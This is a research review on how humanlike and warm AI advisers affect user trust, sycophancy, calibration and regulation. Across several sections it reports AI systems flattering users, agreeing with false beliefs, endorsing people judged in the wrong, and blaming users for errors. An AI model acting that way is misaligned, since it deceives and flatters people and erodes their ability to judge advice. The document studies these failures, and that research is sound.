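In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Over three experiments, trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, which they called trust resilience. This effect was larger when there was more uncertainty. The differences between advisers largely disappeared when the advisers also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, which suggests that changing an adviser's behaviour could make up for its machinelike appearance.

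However, a replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), found little evidence that trust in any of the agents it tested was resilient. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, saw a recommendation from a human, robot, smart speaker or computer agent, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The agents' reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero, and trust declined differently for different agents. Everyone dealt with all four agents, which may have made the decline more obvious than with a single adviser.

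How well trust holds up after a mistake may also have little to do with how humanlike the adviser appears. Law, Følstad and van As (2022), in *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, studied customer-service chatbots that sometimes failed to keep a conversation going. Their results cast doubt on the idea that human-likeness affects trust. Participants trusted the chatbots less after these failures, but did not carry their reduced trust over to the next task.

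### Angry customers

The best evidence that human-likeness can make failure worse comes from customer service. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) first analysed 461,689 conversations with a phone company's chatbot, which had a cartoon face and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. They took a customer's use of the chatbot's name as a sign that the customer was treating it like a person. Using the name was linked to lower satisfaction among customers who wrote angry words, but not among those who wrote none. Only 7.5% of the conversations had a satisfaction rating, and the result only just reached statistical significance. Some angry customers might also have used the name sarcastically because the chatbot had already failed them.

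An experiment avoided that last problem. Participants imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. They contacted either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and used the word "I". Neither could get them a new camera before the trip, and both promised at the end that a representative would be in touch. In the angry version of the story, the delivery had also been late and customer service had already passed the customer from one person to another. A separate experiment used a sad story. The table shows the average ratings out of five stars.

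| Customer's mood | Automated center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 (not significant) |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Human-likeness lowered ratings from angry customers by half a star and raised ratings from sad ones by slightly more. But when Crolic and colleagues tested the stories on other people, even the story for "neutral" customers scored 5.46 out of 7 for anger and frustration, compared with 6.06 for the angry one. Human-likeness may therefore lower ratings only when people are very angry.

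Crolic and colleagues think that a name and a face make people expect more of a chatbot, and that angry people are quicker to blame and punish it when it falls short. Their later experiments support this. The humanlike chatbot did not harm angry customers' opinion of the company if it solved their problem or if they expected less of it beforehand. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) suggests playing down a chatbot's abilities, as the workplace messaging service Slack did with a chatbot that introduced itself as "just a bot".

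These experiments measured only satisfaction, and a customer could give Jamie two stars and still follow the instructions for returning the camera.

### Can an algorithm learn from its mistakes?

People may forgive human advisers because they expect them to improve. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought human forecasters were better than the model at learning from mistakes. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested whether changing this belief would make people more willing to use an algorithm.

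In one experiment, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm should evaluate someone's personality, with a chance to win $1 if they picked an accurate evaluation. They knew nothing about the psychologist's record, and their information about the algorithm's record varied.

| Algorithm's record | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| No information | 26.7% |
| 80% correct | 50.5% |
| 60% correct in the first 3 months, 70% in the first 6 months, 80% in the first year | 66.3% |

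Reich and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to evidence of learning. But if the algorithm made equal numbers of evaluations in each half of the year, it must have been right 90% of the time in the second half to reach 80% overall. People may have chosen it because it now seemed more accurate than an algorithm with a steady 80% record, a sensible choice whether or not they cared about learning.

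The name alone can also affect whether people rely on an algorithm. When people could estimate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to an "algorithm", 43.6% chose the algorithm. When the researchers called it a "machine learning algorithm", 66.7% did. This label gave no evidence of accuracy, so it could increase reliance whether or not the algorithm was any good.

Participants in these experiments read about past mistakes but did not experience any. Reich and colleagues cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues (2021) in which people forecasting the number of calls to a call centre relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve.

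### Friends, servants and apologies

An adviser's manner may matter more once it has made a mistake. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), 132 students in Shanghai played seven rounds of an investment game with a chatbot whose messages were written by a hidden researcher. In each round, students received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to invest on the chatbot's advice. It wrote casually to some students, calling them "friend", and like a servant to others, calling them "Master". The investments lost money in rounds 4 and 6.

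In the first round, before anything went wrong, students invested 76 coins with the friendly Tobi and 66 with the servant. This is a clearer effect on behaviour than most experiments on warmth have found. After the first loss, students' trust in the friend fell by 1.53 points on a ten-point scale, while their trust in the servant fell by 2.58.

Mou and colleagues conclude that friendship reduces the damage to trust and makes trust easier to repair, but their tests support only part of this. Neither the fall in the amount invested after the first loss nor its later recovery differed significantly between the two versions, and ratings of trust did not recover faster for the friend. Both versions also played human roles, so the experiment compared two kinds of relationship rather than a humanlike chatbot with a machinelike one. A loss on one investment may also be due to bad luck rather than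 bad advice.

*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) compares ways an AI doctor can respond to an error. In the experiment, 512 people in China imagined consulting an AI doctor about fish oil and receiving advice that conflicted with what they already knew. Their average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale. They then read a follow-up message in which the AI either took the blame or blamed the user for giving too little information, and offered either facts or sympathy. Average trust rose to 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss. Because everyone read a follow-up, the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one.

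Taking the blame worked better overall, but the benefit depended on how the AI looked.

| Trust after the follow-up (out of 7) | AI took the blame | AI blamed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat window | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| Humanlike doctor | 4.01 | 4.06 |

Blaming the user hindered the recovery of trust when the advice came through an ordinary chat window, but made almost no difference when it came from a humanlike doctor. Chen and colleagues suggest that people are more understanding towards something that seems human, and that an AI doctor need not always take full responsibility. But a developer could also use a humanlike appearance to make an excuse more acceptable.

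Explaining unexpected behaviour can prevent some of the loss of trust. In an experiment by Kox (2024), people trusted a robot less after it behaved unexpectedly if they had little information about what it was doing, but not if they had more. The extra information did not change how much good or bad outcomes affected trust.

These studies don't show that an apology makes people rely more on the next piece of advice. Chen and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire. Researchers did measure behaviour in the investment game, but a casual "Uh-oh, friend!" protected later investments no better than a formal expression of regret. An apology also doesn't help users judge whether the next answer will be right, but an explanation might. If users know that an AI doctor used an unreliable source, for example, they can be wary of other answers based on it.

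### Why the results differ

Both predictions could be right if human-likeness affects trust in two ways. Suppose trust changes according to this formula:

change in trust = *k* × (experienced accuracy − expected accuracy)

Here *k* is how strongly the user reacts. If *k* is 0.5, a user who expects a plain adviser to be right 80% of the time but finds it right 60% of the time loses 10 points of trust. If a human face raises the expected accuracy to 90%, the loss grows to 15 points. If the face instead makes the user more forgiving and lowers *k* to 0.3, the loss shrinks to 6 points. If it does both, the loss is 9 points, close to the plain adviser's 10.

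Anger probably raises *k*, which would explain why the same chatbot did worse with angry customers and better with sad ones. Expectations probably also differed between the experiments. Crolic's customers had not used the chatbot before and could judge its abilities only by its appearance. People who received gradually worsening advice had already seen how well their adviser performed, so its appearance affected their expectations less.

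The kind of error may matter too. A customer with a broken camera knows at once that the chatbot hasn't solved the problem, but someone who receives a doubtful answer may not be sure it is wrong, and can more easily give a likeable adviser the benefit of the doubt. This fits the finding that uncertainty increased trust resilience.

There is less evidence about how the stakes affect trust after a mistake. Reich and colleagues found that a chance to receive the artwork an adviser chose did not change how people responded to evidence of learning, but the artwork was a poster, so the stakes were low. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust* argues that people feel more betrayed when an AI that seems to make its own choices fails them. If so, human-likeness could do more harm after a serious medical or financial error than after a bad film recommendation. An experiment could test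 this by varying both the seriousness of the error and the adviser's appearance.

### When should users lose trust?

Losing trust slowly helps after a rare error but does harm when the adviser has become worse. Suppose an adviser is normally right 95% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that a faulty update has reduced its accuracy to 50%. The faulty version is ten times as likely to give a wrong answer (50% against 5%). After one error, the chance that the adviser is faulty rises from 1% to about 9%. After two errors in a row it is about 50%, and after three it is 91%.

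A user who abandons the adviser after one error is therefore probably giving up a good one, while a user who keeps following it after three errors in a row is probably relying on a faulty one. Whatever the adviser's name or face, a user who would be right 75% of the time alone loses 20 correct answers in every 100 by abandoning the good adviser and 25 by staying with the faulty one.

Losing trust slowly can be a mistake, although the word "resilience" makes it sound like a strength. In the experiment by de Visser and colleagues and its replication, the advice got worse, and by the end of the replication it was always wrong, so people who kept following it would have been overrelying. The model in the 2015 experiments had not become worse, so people who abandoned it were underrelying.

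Users can tell the two situations apart only if they find out when the adviser was wrong. The students who debated physics and logic questions with an AI took its record into account only when they learned the correct answers. A humanlike feature can help if it gives similar information. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, people became better at judging when to accept advice if changes in the adviser's tone of voice helped them predict its failures. A monotone voice, or one whose tone varied without meaning, did not improve their judgment.

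## What do developers trade off when they make an assistant warm, and what does the law require?

In most experiments on warmth, researchers keep the advice the same and change only its wording. Developers can't count on doing the same, because training a model to sound kinder may also change its answers. Users may then get worse advice as well as feel differently about it.

### How a model gets its manner

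A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then shape its manner with further training. They can train it on example conversations in the style they want, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They can also have people compare pairs of replies, train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, and reward the language model for replies that the second model scores highly. After training, they can adjust its tone with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

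Training on people's preferences can reward agreement. Suppose users with a mistaken belief approve of 60% of replies that correct them and 75% of replies that agree with them. Training on their approval will push the model towards agreeing. Ratings from users who are right don't offset this, because the accurate reply also agrees with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy".

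In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update.

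### Does training for warmth cause errors?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth reduces accuracy even when training doesn't reward approval. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

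| Test | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when it included a false belief. For example, when a user said they were feeling down and that they thought the Earth was flat, one warm model agreed that it was.

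Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 7 points higher. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates for these models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also tended to increase errors, but by less, and less consistently, than training did.

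The 2025 preprint had a blunter title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. In the final version, Ibrahim and colleagues say only that warmth "can" reduce accuracy, not that every way of making a model warm does so.

### Is the training data to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the missing comparison is a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the original, and used it to train three small models. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, calculated from the published results.

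| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical exam questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, meaning that training on long, casual conversations makes a model worse at the short factual questions in the tests because the two differ.

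This doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study kept their accuracy, since they learned from the same conversations as the warm ones. Both controls also have weaknesses, because rewriting replies in a direct style might improve them, and copying the original replies, which came from an early ChatGPT, could make a newer model worse. The table also covers only plain questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest gaps when users were sad or mistaken.

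Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth does reduce accuracy. With a system prompt to be warm in all cases, the trivia score of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. The model was given no extra training, so training data can't have caused the drop. A prompt to be warm on emotional matters and direct on factual ones produced the best trivia score.

The researchers also built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone suited the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user sought agreement, and warm for emotional support. One test checked whether a model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Honesty on this test fell by an average of 15 points in the uniformly warm models and rose by 2 points in the others.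 Warmth in every reply therefore seems riskier than warmth where it suits the subject, although some of the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found may come from retraining itself.

Even a modest loss of accuracy could matter if warmth also makes users more likely to follow wrong answers, because the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and people follow half of the wrong ones, making 50 mistakes. If warmth adds 7.4 percentage points to the error rate and raises the share of wrong answers that people follow to 60%, they make 104 mistakes. These figures are illustrative, and both teams tested models well behind today's best.

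### Advice that takes the user's side

Models can also be too agreeable about matters that have no factual answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

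The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives, and it either supported or criticised them. The table shows how much flattery changed their answers on seven-point scales.

| | First story experiment | Second story experiment | Live chat |
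|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also rated the flattering adviser's ability and integrity 6% to 9% higher in the first story experiment and the live chat, and said they were more likely to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those the adviser had flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

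The first experiment also tested friendliness separately from flattery, by giving half of the replies a warm, humanlike style and half a neutral one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, people who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but flattery influenced both groups equally.

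A neutral style may help disguise flattery. Stanford University (2026) describes a model's reply to someone who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants often described flattering models as objective or fair, and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

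The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read even noncommittal replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The forum's verdict is also an imperfect standard. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human comparison depends on whether people use an AI as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. We expect more agreement from some of these roles than from others.

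### Can a model be warm without being agreeable?

People can be kind while disagreeing, so a model should be able to learn to do this too. *FIGS* (2026), a test for sycophancy, includes 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair reaches the conclusion the evidence supports, and the other agrees with the user instead. Developers can use such pairs to check that they are measuring agreement and not penalising empathy.

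Warmth and sycophancy may be harder to separate inside a model. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity to raise or lower particular traits. Lowering sycophancy also made the model less warm, even with the overlap between the two adjustments removed. This may be a limit of the technique, and training on examples of warm disagreement could work better. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest replies from skilled therapists as one source of such examples.

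### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. In an earlier version, it asked them to be "empathetic" and "engaging" but not sycophantic. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced these values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

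Three of the five core values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec bear on trust in advice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Care is broader than a kind tone and means paying attention to people's circumstances and doing work they can rely on. The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI had already added guidance in 2025 against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

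*OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, notes that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully meet these aims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which give a model little help with difficult cases. A user who is grieving and also mistaken about a medicine would be such a case.

In the system card for GPT-5, the report published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI said it had scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but they suggest that training can reduce sycophancy as well as cause it.

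Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Claude should be warm but must not tell even white lies, and should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It may use another name if a business gives it one, but must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should encourage them to have other sources of support too.

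*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, discusses limiting first-person language, avoiding humanlike images and reminding users that an assistant is not a person. These were options for developers to consider, not rules for Google's products.

### How much human-likeness should developers allow?

The people who make these choices may have little to guide them. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers in late 2023. Participants meant different things by "humanlike", including back-and-forth conversation, humour and common comma mistakes. One engineer who was struggling to write guidelines asked, "how can you even define what it is to be human?" Several worried that fluent answers made errors harder to notice.

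Only four of the 30 worked on training models, and companies have published much more guidance since then. The study is therefore better evidence of how the wider industry saw the problem than of how the largest developers choose a model's tone today.

Some argue that developers should limit human-likeness by default, since users may overestimate a system that seems human. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) extends this position to conversation itself, arguing that chatbots give users an illusion of control, and recommends more systems that people use without chatting. A tax program with labelled fields, for instance, shows users which facts its answer depends on. But a form can't respond to a question its designer didn't expect, and people can act on a wrong number from a form as readily as one from a chatbot.

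Díaz and colleagues prefer to treat human-likeness as a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, which developers should manage rather than minimise everywhere. Human-likeness can also make a system easier to use or help people judge when to trust it. This approach would permit a warm tone in an app for lonely people and perhaps discourage it in one that recommends drug doses. Its weakness is that it relies on developers to predict the harm, even though they profit when users return.

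Others would choose how warm to make an assistant by culture as well as by setting, because people in different countries react differently to the same features. A single worldwide default would ignore those differences and disappoint the many users who say they want more humanlike systems. But the evidence on national differences is still too limited to set a separate level of warmth for each country, and a preference for a friendly tone doesn't justify less accurate advice.

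The experiments support managing particular risks more than setting a general limit on human-likeness. Names and faces have had little measurable effect on whether people follow advice, so removing them would probably prevent few mistakes. Flattery is a better target because it changed people's judgments whether the tone was warm or neutral.

### The law in December 2026

Most of the new rules on humanlike AI are about deception or emotional attachment. Few deal with whether people trust advice too much.

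| Rule | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: telling people they are dealing with an AI | In force since August 2026 | Deception |
| EU AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Deception and manipulation |
| EU AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 | Includes overreliance |
| California's companion-chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Deception and attachment |
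| California's law on AI and health credentials | In force since January 2026 | False authority in health advice |
| China's measures on humanlike AI services | In force since July 2026 | Attachment and psychological harm |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This protects people who might mistake a chatbot for a person but does little for those who already know. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew were just as open to flattery. The Act's ban on manipulation applies only to techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

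Article 14 is the part of the Act that deals most directly with overreliance. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, to enable human supervisors to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. The article doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about tax or headaches.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but not bots that companies use only for customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. A separate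 law, AB 489, forbids AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. This addresses one reason people might trust wrong advice, but a chatbot can still give wrong advice without claiming a credential.

China has the most detailed rules for humanlike services. The government published a draft in December 2025, which Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe as an attempt to tackle addiction and other psychological harms. Five agencies issued the final measures, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They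 exclude customer-service bots and other systems without such interaction.

Providers must take steps against addiction and give extra protection to children and older people. According to Latham & Watkins, they must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The rules would probably not cover a friendly chatbot that gives financial advice but offers no emotional relationship, however much its users trusted it.

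A chatbot could therefore disclose that it is an AI, claim no credentials and discourage dependence, yet still flatter users into a bad decision. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to treat sycophancy as a separate category of harm and to require developers to test for it before releasing a model. Such tests would examine the advice itself and apply to a plain-spoken assistant as well as one with a name and a face.

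## What helps people trust AI advice only when it is right?

Anything that makes people suspicious of a chatbot will make them follow less of its wrong advice, but they may also reject more of its right advice. A good remedy makes people less likely to follow wrong advice without leading them to reject more good advice.

### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest measure of trust calibration is the calibration gap, which is users' average confidence in a set of answers minus the share of those answers that are right. If users are 85% confident on average and 70% of the answers are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. However, too much confidence in some answers can cancel out too little confidence in others, so the gap can be small even when users misjudge many answers.

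| User's confidence | Number of answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 80% |

Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the gap is zero, although the user's confidence was 20 points too high for half of the answers and 20 points too low for the rest. Expected calibration error avoids this problem by sorting answers into groups by confidence and ignoring the direction of each difference:

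expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × size of the difference between confidence and accuracy)

In the example it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

A user can have a calibration error of zero and still have no idea which answers are wrong, for example by giving 75% confidence to each of 100 answers when 75 are right. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures like expected calibration error, which come from research on classification, miss many failures of language models, especially when an agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, check its results or ask for help.

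### What users can tell from an explanation

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and researchers can treat these as its confidence. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this confidence the text conveys to users. They gave 301 Americans 40 answers each from one of three models and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Of these, 122 people saw the model's ordinary explanations, and the other 179 saw versions in which the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure".

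| | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

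With ordinary explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities separated them much better. Users of the two older models were also clearly overconfident. The choice of questions may have exaggerated their overconfidence, because the researchers deliberately included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right but 85% of a larger sample, so a user whose confidence matched its accuracy on the larger sample would have looked overconfident on the selected questions.

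Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training models on people's preferences may have encouraged long, convincing explanations.

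The results in the table's last column are partly simulated. The researchers varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, then kept only the cases where the two matched. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which probably makes the method look better than it is. For GPT-3.5, however, the average result over all possible cut-offs was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

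Better calibration did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people see when to doubt an answer, but they had no better answer of their own. A signal of doubt is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

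### "I'm not sure, but"

People rely on AI answers much more when the wording sounds certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm completely sure it's".

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such phrases in a more realistic task. 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another group, half opened with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but". The table shows how often people answered correctly.

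| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Across all eight questions, first-person hedges raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The rise to 67.9% with general hedges was not significant. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

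Both kinds of hedge reduced overreliance but caused some underreliance. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so users could not use them to judge whether an answer was right. A model that hedged mainly on its wrong answers could do much better, but models have not been good at this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models seldom hedged, and a 2023 experiment in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

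More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a small OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no scores.

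Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step made them less confident in their own answers but also less likely to search the web or open the links, as if reading the scores were a form of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The scores came from the model itself and were not selected for quality, so the study tested today's imperfect signals and does not show what good ones could do.

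### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Sources have given more encouraging results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They looked for sources and took contradictions as a warning. The researchers then tested the effects of sources and contradictions on 308 Americans. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had got these questions right. A fictional model called Theta was again right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

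| Participants who answered correctly | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people follow it less when it was wrong and, if anything, more when it was right, although the second effect was not statistically significant by itself. No other remedy in these experiments improved reliance in both cases.

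The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links chatbots provide. They made people more confident even when Theta was wrong, and some participants wrote that just having links made an answer more credible. Poor or invented sources could therefore increase overreliance.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). The explanation about Brazil, for example, answered "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil had about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but this would not help with wrong answers that have consistent explanations,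 which misled people most.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such steps cognitive forcing functions. They reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people explanations for the AI's recommendations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these steps may be least useful to people who give the advice little thought.

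Answering before seeing the AI's advice could also make people stick with a wrong answer. The dermatologists who rated lesions before seeing an AI's opinion switched to correct advice in only 10% of the cases they had first gotten wrong. That experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so answering early may not be the cause, but the result is a reason to measure underreliance whenever designers have people answer first.

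In some experiments on reliance, including the one with dermatologists, all participants give an answer before seeing the AI's advice. If committing to an answer first does reduce overreliance, these experiments may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in everyday use, where they usually ask a chatbot before forming a view. People who ask because they have no idea of the answer also can't commit to one first.

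### Taking out humanlike phrasing

Developers could also remove phrases that make a model sound like a person. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* says that current models may mislead users with empathy and pleasantries, which can make a system seem more competent, and with plain statements that show no doubt, which readers take as confident. The paper suggests rewarding models less for unwarranted certainty during training.

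The case for reducing unwarranted certainty is stronger than the case for removing names, faces and the word "I", which have had little consistent effect on trust. Removing "I" could weaken a useful warning. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge seemed to work better than an impersonal one, although the difference in accuracy was not significant. Neither hedge made the AI seem more human.

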